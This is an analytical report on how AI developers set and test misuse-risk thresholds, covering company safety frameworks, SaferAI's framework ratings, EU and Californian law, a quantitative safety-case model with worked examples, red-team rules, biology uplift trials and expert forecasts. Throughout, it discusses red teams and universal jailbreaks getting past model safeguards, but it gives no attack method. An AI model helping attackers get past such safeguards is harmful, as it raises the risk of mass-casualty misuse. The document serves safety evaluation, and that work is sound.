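Capability has sometimes been judged separately from risk under Anthropic's thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

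A company can cross a capability threshold without having built a model that meets it. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company observes "or expect[s]". In November 2026 it told investors that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A document published a day earlier had said that Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, although this assessment was uncertain.

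Both cases concern automated research, but a threshold for misuse can work the same way. A model with dangerous knowledge of biology may be far above the capability threshold and still add very little risk if its developer gives it only to a few dozen vetted researchers.

Risk can also rise while the model and its safeguards stay the same. Suppose the developer in the biological example has released its model with safeguards that stop 80% of the groups. The assistant adds 40 deaths a year, which is within T. Then a war or a new extremist movement doubles the number of groups from 20 to 40 a year, and the assistant adds 80 deaths a year. The capability threshold is also out of date. To keep an unprotected model within T, the developer would have to lower the threshold to the score that corresponds to a success rate of 2.25 in 10,000.

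Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to track changes in the outside world, such as criminals' growing use of language models, or new software tools that make an existing model more effective. Few developers promised this in their 2025 frameworks. On this criterion, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave ten of twelve companies 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored 50%, and Meta scored 25% for acknowledging that money may become less of an obstacle to misuse over time.

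### The limits in company frameworks

Most companies use two limits in sequence, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first is a capability threshold. When a model crosses it, the company tests whether the model with its safeguards is safe enough to deploy or develop further. In principle, this second test is about the remaining risk. The Forum describes it as a judgement that takes into account the model's abilities, the expected effect of the safeguards and society's resilience.

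The companies word the second test loosely, however. In the frameworks that the Forum surveyed, OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether its own "appropriately mitigate" it. An outsider cannot tell from these phrases how much remaining risk would be too much.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It has four capability thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons and none for cyberattacks. The higher weapons threshold concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if the model could take the place of a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. There are perhaps only hundreds of such specialists.

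For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their model will not make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This is close to a limit on added risk, but Anthropic does not quantify "significantly". The company expects to meet the standard itself but does not guarantee that it will.

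Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used stronger wording, but also gave no number. It committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Under the current version, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after its safeguards, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Readers can therefore learn how large Anthropic thinks the risk is, but they have no T to compare it with.

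**OpenAI's** April 2025 framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels of capability. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't state what probability of such harm is acceptable. For misuse, the company wants safeguards that resist jailbreaks, detect harmful use and restrict access to trusted users, but it doesn't specify how well any of these must work. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging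 Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", which the company associates with a "heightened risk of severe harm". Most areas have only one such level. The company recommends a standard of security against theft for each level and explains why. For misuse by customers, it lists safeguards that it "may include" but sets no standard they must meet.

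Meta's 2025 framework starts from outcomes the company wants to prevent and works back to the abilities an attacker would need. One outcome is a fully automated break-in to a corporate network that follows best security practice. Meta places each model at a "Moderate", "High" or "Critical" level, depending partly on whether it plans a closed deployment, a limited release or an open-weight release. The same model could therefore be at a higher level as a free download than as a hosted service, so Meta's levels reflect risk more closely than a pure measure of ability would. But Meta does not explain what counts as moderate, and it considers only whether the model would "uniquely enable" an outcome.

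In its August 2025 framework, xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Like OpenAI, it specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely. Every capable model has some chance of contributing to 100 deaths, so the threshold could forbid almost every release or almost none, depending on the probability xAI accepts. A draft of the framework also contained specific capability thresholds, but xAI dropped them from the final version. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

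The names of these limits can mislead. A reader who sees that a model is "below the risk threshold" might reasonably assume that someone has estimated the expected harm, when the company may only have tested the model's abilities. OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for limits that described what a model could do, as Koessler and colleagues point out, although by 2026 the company was using "capability threshold" for the line that Astra had crossed. Anthropic still mixes the terms, and its current policy introduces a table of capabilities by referring to evaluations that determine whether a model has passed "risk thresholds". The Frontier Model Forum also calls Meta's levels risk thresholds. These levels take account of how Meta plans to release a model, but they don't specify a likelihood of harm. Google DeepMind's term is the clearest because it contains the word "capability".

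### SaferAI's comparison of twelve frameworks

The most detailed comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI. They assessed twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0%, for not mentioning a practice, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored the fourth, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

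Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. On defining a risk tolerance, every company scored below 25%.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Defining a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | below 10% |

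Meta ranked first on risk tolerance because it names the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. The researchers gave it 75% on one of the criteria for this. That is a fairly generous reading of "tolerance", since a list of bad outcomes does not include an acceptable probability for each. No company expressed its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, and almost none described how it had set its tolerance or whom it had consulted.

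The limits that companies could derive from a risk tolerance were also weak. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on stating capability thresholds in numbers, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". One of the few numerical thresholds was the one OpenAI set for self-improving AI. It applies if developing a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months.

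No company scored above 10% on measurable limits for its misuse safeguards. The researchers gave a jailbreak success rate below 1% as an example of such a limit. xAI's low score is odd, because its ceiling of 1 in 20 is a similar, though weaker, limit. The researchers also looked for an argument that each capability threshold, paired with its safeguard requirement, would keep the remaining risk within the company's tolerance. The best score was 50%, for Google DeepMind's reasoning about theft. These scores follow almost automatically from the previous ones, because a company without a definite tolerance has nothing to compare the remaining risk with.

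The criteria come from the framework that Campos and colleagues proposed. Three of them, Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, also worked on the study. The scores therefore measure how far companies follow SaferAI's own recommendations, though these draw on established practice in aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI had also contributed to the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Another set of ratings, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI scored them almost equally. The researchers attribute the difference to judging only the framework documents themselves.

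Because of that decision, a company can score well for promises it does not keep. The study mentions that xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could have gained points for stating precisely that it would tolerate a million deaths a year. The low scores on risk tolerance are still convincing, because anyone can check whether a published framework gives a number for acceptable risk. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

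### What the law asks

European law requires developers of the most capable models to set limits, but largely lets them choose the level. A developer whose model poses systemic risk under the AI Act can show that it complies by signing the Act's code of practice and supplying a framework to the EU AI Office. In the framework, the developer must set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk it has identified. These are normally measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer must explain why a model that satisfies the criteria poses an acceptable risk, and leave a safety margin.

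The code allows developers to include risk estimates in the tiers but does not require it, so a developer can sign the code without stating a T. But the developer must justify its tiers, and it would be hard to argue convincingly that a level of capability is acceptable without saying something about how much harm it might lead to.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk using the same figures as New York's RAISE Act, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, including expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

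The statute's definition treats misuse for weapons and hacking differently. It covers a person who gets advice from a model at every stage of building a weapon, but it may not cover a criminal who directs a model step by step through a ruinous attack on a hospital network, because a human supervised the attack. A developer that based its limits only on the statute could miss a large part of cyber misuse.

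Anthropic does not rely on California's legal definition of "catastrophic risk" in its own policy, and addresses that definition in a separate compliance document. In the policy, it generally uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would be large enough for the Californian definition but far smaller than Anthropic's examples.

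California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although SaferAI's researchers note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine gives developers a reason to keep their limits vague. If a company promises that its model will answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, an investigator can test the model and count the answers. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to reduce risk to a "moderate" level.

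## How misuse risk is estimated

To compare the risk from an assistant with T before release, a developer has to estimate that risk from quantities that people can test, or at least argue about one at a time. Clymer and colleagues base their estimate on attempts by novices. They count as an attempt any case in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by the route in question.

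### The model in the 2025 safety case

Experts on the threat supply most of the inputs. They estimate the number of attempts a year (a), the average damage from a successful attempt (D), and how long attackers keep trying. This last input is a distribution, f(t), because some people give up early and others persist for a year or more. They also draw a curve, p₀(t), for the chance that an attempt succeeds after t weeks of work without the AI assistant.

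Another curve, p₁(t), gives the chance of success with an unguarded version of the assistant, which answers every request. Experts use tests of what the model can do to estimate both this curve and Q, the number of harmful requests an attacker would make per week. E(r), the total time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards, comes from the red team's results.

Four equations connect these inputs (in slightly simplified notation). The added risk, U, is the yearly risk with the guarded assistant minus the yearly risk with no assistant:

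U = R₂ − R₀

The risk with no assistant is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success. The integral calculates that average by weighting each length of attempt by how common it is:

R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

The risk with the guarded assistant has the same form but uses a different success curve, p₂(t):

R₂ = a × D × ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt

The last equation derives p₂ from p₁ by adding the time that attackers lose to the safeguards:

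p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

Here r/Q is the time an attacker would take to make r requests to an unguarded assistant, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. For example, an attacker who makes 10 requests a week makes 300 in 30 weeks. If the safeguards add another 30 weeks, the attacker needs 60 weeks to reach the chance of success that the unguarded assistant would have given after 30.

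The 23 May 2025 version of the paper has p₁ instead of p₀ in the equation for R₀. This must be a mistake, because Clymer and colleagues define p₀ as the curve for a world with no assistant. As printed, the equation would subtract the risk of the unguarded assistant from that of the guarded one, so no guarded assistant could ever appear to add risk.

If getting past the safeguards takes far more time than the assistant's help would save, experts can see that without using the equations. The equations are meant for less obvious cases.

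### A worked example

In an invented example, novices make 10 attempts a year by some route, each success causes $1 billion in damage, and the safeguards double the time an attacker needs.

| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success, no assistant | Success, unguarded | Success, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 30 weeks | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 60 weeks | 10% | 5% | 15% | 6% |
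| Yearly risk | | $80m | $390m | $120m |
| Added risk | | | $310m | $40m |

With no assistant, the average chance of success is 0.3 × 1% plus 0.1 × 5%, or 0.8%. Ten attempts a year therefore produce 0.08 expected successes, at an expected cost of $80 million. The guarded figures come from doubling the time an attempt takes, so a guarded attempt of 60 weeks has the same 6% chance of success as an unguarded one of 30 weeks. The other two guarded figures are the unguarded chances after 5 and 15 weeks, which are 0% and 2% in this example.

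If T is $100 million a year, the developer can release the guarded assistant but not the unguarded one. However, the guarded assistant reaches T at 25 attempts a year, and at 30 it adds $120 million and could not be released. A developer would find it hard to show that the true number of attempts is 10 and not 30, since people who try and fail in private leave few records.

The added risk also depends on how the delay is spread over an attempt. The safeguards in the example slow the attacker at a steady rate. Suppose instead that an attacker needs five weeks to find a universal jailbreak and loses no time after that. A 10-week attempt loses five weeks under either set of safeguards, but a 60-week attempt loses only five weeks instead of 30. The added risk then rises to about $195 million, assuming the probability of success rises linearly between the figures given. A developer that summarised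 its red-team results as "hours until the first success" would miss this difference.

### The six assumptions

The model depends on six assumptions:

1. A novice can succeed by this route only by spending at least two weeks on it.
2. A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires.
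5. Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded assistant, but spend more time getting past the safeguards.
6. Attackers aim to get a fixed number of requests answered per day and would gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. In several cases this is hard to do.

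The developer can easily relax the two-week minimum by counting shorter efforts as attempts. But Clymer and colleagues say this kind of safety case is difficult to justify if a handful of answers is enough to cause great harm.

The expected number of successful attacks is the sum of each attempt's chance of success, whether or not the attempts are independent. Links between attempts raise the expected harm if they improve those chances, for instance because attackers share a jailbreak. A developer can allow for this by assuming that every attacker has the best method any red-teamer found.

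The fixed number of attempts is a bigger problem. The equations use the same a with and without the assistant, but an assistant might encourage people to try who otherwise would not. Suppose the guarded assistant in the example raises the number of attempts from 10 to 15. The yearly risk with it is then $180 million, and the added risk is $100 million. A developer that used 15 both with and without the assistant, to be cautious, would calculate an added risk of only $60 million. The same problem arises if the assistant makes a successful attack more damaging. Anterola and colleagues avoid it by letting every factor differ with and without AI.

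The assumption that attackers keep making the same requests can even make an assistant with safeguards appear to reduce harm below the level expected with no assistant. If the safeguards in the example quadrupled the time needed, the guarded chances of success would fall to 0%, 0.5% and 2%, and the added risk would be minus $45 million. But an attacker can stop using an assistant that is too much trouble and do no worse than without it. The developer should therefore never let the guarded curve fall below the curve for no assistance, which makes the added risk in this case zero.

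Clymer and colleagues advise choosing an upper bound for the number of requests. A high number is cautious in the test of how quickly the developer repairs weaknesses, because the red team can use each jailbreak more often before it is repaired. In the last equation, however, a high number lowers the estimated risk, because an attacker who needs more requests to make the same progress loses more time to the safeguards. If the developer doubled Q in the example and changed nothing else, the guarded assistant's added risk would fall from $40 million to zero. A cautious developer would therefore need a high number for the repair test and a low one for the equation.

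E(r) also varies from person to person, so Clymer and colleagues treat it as a random variable. Suppose half the attackers get past the safeguards with no delay, while the other half need three times as long as they would without safeguards. The average time doubles, as in the example. But the first half succeed as often as they would with an unguarded assistant, and the second half do no better than they would with no assistant. The added risk is therefore half of $310 million, or $155 million, instead of $40 million. The developer has to average the risks, because averaging the times understates the risk from people for whom the safeguards fail.

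### When a red team's result is an upper bound

The estimate is conservative only if real attackers would need at least as long as the red team did. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to be more skilled, on average, than individual novices, and to have at least the same resources. If the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards, the red team should have that description too. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than their colleagues, so that poor results caused by boredom aren't mistaken for evidence of strong safeguards.

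The rules of the test favour the red team. Its members may rephrase a request, split it into parts and take the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers at particular times. After each submission, a grader tells the red-teamer how close the answer is to what the model would have given without safeguards. A novice attacker gets no such feedback and may waste weeks acting on a wrong answer.

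A poorly chosen set of requests can weaken the result. Experts on the threat write the requests to cover each stage of the route, and keep them from the staff who build the safeguards so that they cannot tune the safeguards to the test. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to contractors, the developer can use milder ones, but it then has to show that the safeguards refuse them just as thoroughly as the real ones. Otherwise the red team might struggle with the milder requests even though the safeguards would let the dangerous ones through.

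The developer measures the effect of account bans separately, because a red team that kept losing its accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, a red-teamer who would have been banned keeps the account and receives a time penalty. Another red team estimates the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust it based on their judgement of what criminals could do with illegal methods that the team may not use. If the experts overestimate how much bans slow criminals down, the whole curve shifts and the developer underestimates the risk.

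In another adjustment, the developer repairs known weaknesses during the test whenever a red-teamer has had three requests answered, as well as every 24 hours, as it does after release. The limit is three because experts judge that a novice could not use more than three answers a day. Without this rule, someone with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the first repair. But the rule makes the safeguards in the test stronger than those in use, so it is at best neutral, although Clymer and colleagues call it conservative. If an attacker could foresee the next month's questions, they might ask them all in one day, and the test would understate the risk.

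Tests are also much shorter than the longest misuse attempts, so the developer has to extend the red team's curve beyond the data. For a 60-week attempt, most of the curve may be extrapolation. If the red team gets no answers in 200 hours, the developer knows that the first answer takes a long time, but not whether the next hundred would follow quickly.

Clymer and colleagues warn that an overly cautious estimate risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. The inputs are multiplied together, so modest caution in each one compounds. If the developer in the example doubled its best guesses for the number of attempts and the damage, the added risk would rise from $40 million to $160 million, and the assistant would fail. They suggest ways to make the test more realistic, such as giving the red team the requests in the order a novice would need them, but these take more work. A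 developer could also report its best estimate alongside the cautious one, so that decision-makers can see how much of the figure is due to caution.

### Trials with novices

Experiments can inform the curves p₀ and p₁ more directly than the other inputs. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that research on AI and biological risk was at an early stage, often speculative and limited in its methods. The largest experiment since then is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

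Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and paid them to work alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI models and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial compares p₀ with something close to p₁. The participants worked on five tasks that stand in for parts of the work of making a virus. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

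The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants.

These results are weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This analysis deserves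 less weight than the main result because they chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded.

As a rough illustration, if an assistant without safeguards multiplied the no-assistant success rates in the worked example by 1.32, it would add about $26 million a year. The interval would run from a $25 million reduction to a $108 million increase, so the assistant would probably stay below the $100 million limit.

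A study of computer-based tasks, published in the same month, suggests the opposite. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of questions relevant to biological security. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Multiplying the same success rates by 4.16 would give an added risk of about $253 million, and even multiplying by 2.63 would put it above the limit.

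The studies measured different things, so they do not contradict each other. A person can correctly answer a question about a procedure and still fail to carry it out. In the trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The people with AI thought less of its help over the weeks, while those without it grew more convinced it would have helped. The laboratory result is the better guide to p₁ because an attacker has to do the physical work. A developer that relied only on question-and-answer tests could greatly overestimate the risk.

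But the trial could also understate it. Participants spent at most 156 hours in the laboratory, roughly four weeks of full-time work. In the worked example, $250 million of the unguarded assistant's $310 million in added risk comes from attempts lasting 30 or 60 weeks. The people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and some of them might have finished with more time. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate real-world effects.

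The evidence also becomes outdated quickly. The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025 and was six months old when the results appeared. GovAI suggests running trials about every six months and notes that long studies do not fit commercial release schedules. Developers will therefore usually have to infer a new model's p₁ from trials of older ones.

### Expert forecasts of epidemics

The number of attempts and the damage from a success are even harder to study, because no trial can show how many people want to start an epidemic. Estimates of the final risk therefore have to rely on experts' judgement. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in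 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of how well they troubleshoot experiments.

The increase of 1.2 percentage points corresponds to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. It depended on AI matching the top team on a test, which most of the experts surveyed did not expect until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarises the survey, reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Most of the experts therefore underestimated how fast AI would improve, but this does not show that they misjudged its effect on the risk.

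The median expert in the survey put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate dropped to 0.4% if companies also guarded their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. A developer cannot credit the whole reduction to its own safeguards, because the law would account for part of it.

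In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, were closest at 8% and 16%, but they also expected AI to help much more than it did. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain. Still, a safety case that cites "expert assessment" for its success curves should probably draw on skilled forecasters as well as subject experts.

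Parry and colleagues also asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. They answered after o3 had matched the virologists, yet their median was the same as the earlier experts' baseline and well below the 1.5% those experts had estimated if AI reached that level. The respondents and the exact questions differed, but the gap suggests that an expert's estimate depends heavily on how the question is asked.

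When the respondents learned the trial's results, their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 30 did not change their forecast. Respondents also thought the link between laboratory skill and risk was fairly weak. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median risk would rise only to 0.7%. The range of answers was narrower the second time, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

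A developer that sets T as expected harm needs the average of such opinions, but surveys usually report the median. Suppose three experts say 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%. The median is 0.3%, but the average is about 0.44%. If the most worried expert says 10% instead, the median stays the same but the average rises to more than 3%. The decision could then depend on how much weight the developer gives one person's estimate.

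The size of the disaster adds further uncertainty. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report published by GovAI, combines historical cases with expert judgement to estimate risk from capability tests. In its main scenario, AI helps plan attacks and enables another 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen about as complex as influenza. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase is smaller than the one in the 2025 survey, but the report equates it with 12,000 added deaths a year, ten times the minimum implied by the survey. The death toll is higher because the report's figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, while the survey asked only whether deaths would exceed 100,000.

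### Models of AI-enabled cyber harm

Estimates of cyber misuse can draw on many past attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine different kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. For the baseline without significant AI use, they took figures from law enforcement, security companies and past cases, and had an expert review each model.

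Murray and colleagues then asked how the four factors would change if attackers had full use of an AI system that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. For one of the nine risk models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other eight, language models simulated experts. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the total yearly damage.

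In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. No single one of the four factors accounted for most of the increase in every model. This is evidence against the 2025 safety case's assumption that AI affects risk only through the time an attack takes. A developer that applied the safety case's model unchanged to cyber misuse could leave out much of the harm.

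The experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Their estimates also diverged more as the AI's hypothetical abilities grew, so the models' results are least certain for future systems, where a forecast would be most useful. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to the real experts', but often expected a smaller increase in the quantities and were more confident. Using simulated experts throughout could therefore make the total risk look lower and more certain than it is.

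The estimated chance of success is also sensitive to small errors, because an attack in these models succeeds only if every step does. If an attack has five steps and each works half the time, about 3% of attacks succeed. If AI raises each step's chance of success to 60%, almost 8% succeed. In this example, an error of ten percentage points on each step changes the result by a factor of about 2.5. Murray and colleagues also had no suitable test for some skills, such as deceiving people, so they used scores on technical hacking tasks instead. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but hope that publishing them will help experts find where they disagree.

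Developers could eventually check such models against real losses. If a model predicts that damage will grow tenfold but yearly losses do not rise, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests reviewing the model. This is an advantage over the biological estimates, which a few years without an attack can hardly confirm or refute. But many losses go unreported, and defenders use AI too, so steady losses could mean either that the model overstated what attackers gained or that better defences offset a gain it had estimated correctly.

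## What it means to stay below the threshold after correction

A developer's estimate of misuse risk applies to the safeguards as they were when the red team tested them. If someone posts a universal jailbreak after release, an assistant that added $40 million a year in expected damage could add several times as much. Because no developer can promise that its safeguards will never fail, Clymer and colleagues rely instead on the developer's promise to correct the deployment, if the safeguards weaken, in time to keep the added risk below T.

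### The three policies

The developer in the 2025 safety case follows three policies. It tests the assistant and its safeguards, and releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. It keeps testing while the assistant is available, and gives the red team months to search. When the developer predicts from a test that the risk will exceed T, it corrects the deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

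Clymer and colleagues call the length of the one-month grace period arbitrary and say that a real developer should use however long it conservatively expects to need. The acceptable length depends on how quickly attackers could cause harm. A month would be too long if a universal jailbreak allowed someone to cause large-scale harm within a few days, but the developer would have time to react if a novice still needed months of work.

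The argument built on these policies runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer's tests give a cautious estimate of the current risk.
2. Even if all the safeguards suddenly stopped working, the risk would stay below T for the next month.
3. The developer corrects the deployment within a month of identifying a dangerous rise in risk.
4. The risk therefore stays below T.

Clymer and colleagues write that the last step "follows from the definition of the risk threshold", but it doesn't, because T is defined only as the amount of risk that is acceptable. The worst-case forecast is enough for the coming month, because if the risk cannot reach T in that time even without working safeguards, it will stay below T whether or not the developer corrects anything. The promise to correct matters for later months, for which the argument needs two more conditions.

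A correction must reduce the risk enough that the next worst-case forecast is also below the threshold, T. Suppose T is $100 million a year and a total failure of the safeguards would raise the added risk by $30 million within a month. An assistant with an added risk of $65 million passes, because its worst-case forecast is $95 million. The safeguards then fail, the risk rises to $95 million within a month, and the developer reduces it to $90 million. This fulfills the promise in the paper's summary to reduce the risk to below the threshold, but another failure would raise it to $120 million within a month. To keep the risk below T after another failure, the correction has to bring it below $70 million.

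The other condition is that the forecast has to cover the month after the safeguards fail, but the developer's month to correct them begins only when it identifies the problem. If the developer takes half a month to notice the problem and a full month to correct it, the forecast does not cover the last two weeks. According to a footnote in the paper, the month should include the time to notice, which would close this gap, but the safety case itself starts the month at identification.

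With both conditions added, the argument is valid. At any moment, the worst-case forecast covers all the time the developer would need to notice and correct a failure, and after each correction it does so again. A developer that can no longer meet the conditions has to restrict or withdraw the assistant while there is still time.

There is little evidence for the promise itself, however. The safety case cites only the developer's policies, which show what the developer intends to do but not whether it can. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response before release. Records of timed drills would be much better evidence than a policy.

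### When the developer has to act

In the paper's summary, the developer promises to correct the deployment within a month of identifying risk "increasing towards the threshold". In the full safety case, the month starts when the developer identifies "risk above the threshold". By then the risk has already crossed the threshold, so it can stay below the threshold throughout only under the summary's version.

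Suppose the assistant's added risk is $40 million a year, as in the worked example for the estimate of risk, and T is $100 million. A universal jailbreak then starts to spread, and the added risk climbs by $30 million a month, so it would reach T after two months. The developer needs half a month to notice that the risk has passed a given level and another month to correct the deployment, and the correction has no effect until the end of that month.

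| Level that prompts the developer to act | Risk passes this level | Developer notices | Correction complete | Added risk just before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rise above $40m | Month 0 | Month 0.5 | Month 1.5 | $85m |
| $55m | Month 0.5 | Month 1 | Month 2 | $100m |
| T ($100m) | Month 2 | Month 2.5 | Month 3.5 | $145m |

A developer that responds to any rise in risk acts fast enough to stay below T, with a margin of $15 million. If it waits until the risk is above T, it spends a month and a half over the limit, even though it has literally kept the promise in the full safety case.

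The descriptions of the policies differ as well. According to the summary, the developer "responds to emerging attacks" before the estimated risk exceeds T, but a developer that starts responding at $99 million would be at $129 million by the time it finished. The longer description requires correction when a test predicts the risk will exceed T, which is close to what the argument needs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a short summary of the same work, gives the loosest description. It has the developer act "in a timely manner" if the estimated risk "becomes unacceptable", which sets no deadline and suggests the risk has already passed the limit.

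### Setting the alarm

"Increasing towards" T is too broad to use as it stands, since a rise from $40 million to $41 million would qualify. The developer needs an alarm level, which is an amount of added risk below T at which it has to start correcting. If the risk grows by g a month, and the developer needs n months to notice and c months to correct, the highest usable alarm level is:

A = T − g × (n + c)

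In the example, this is 100 − 30 × 1.5, or $55 million. Strictly, the alarm has to sound slightly earlier, because at exactly $55 million the risk reaches T just as the correction takes effect.

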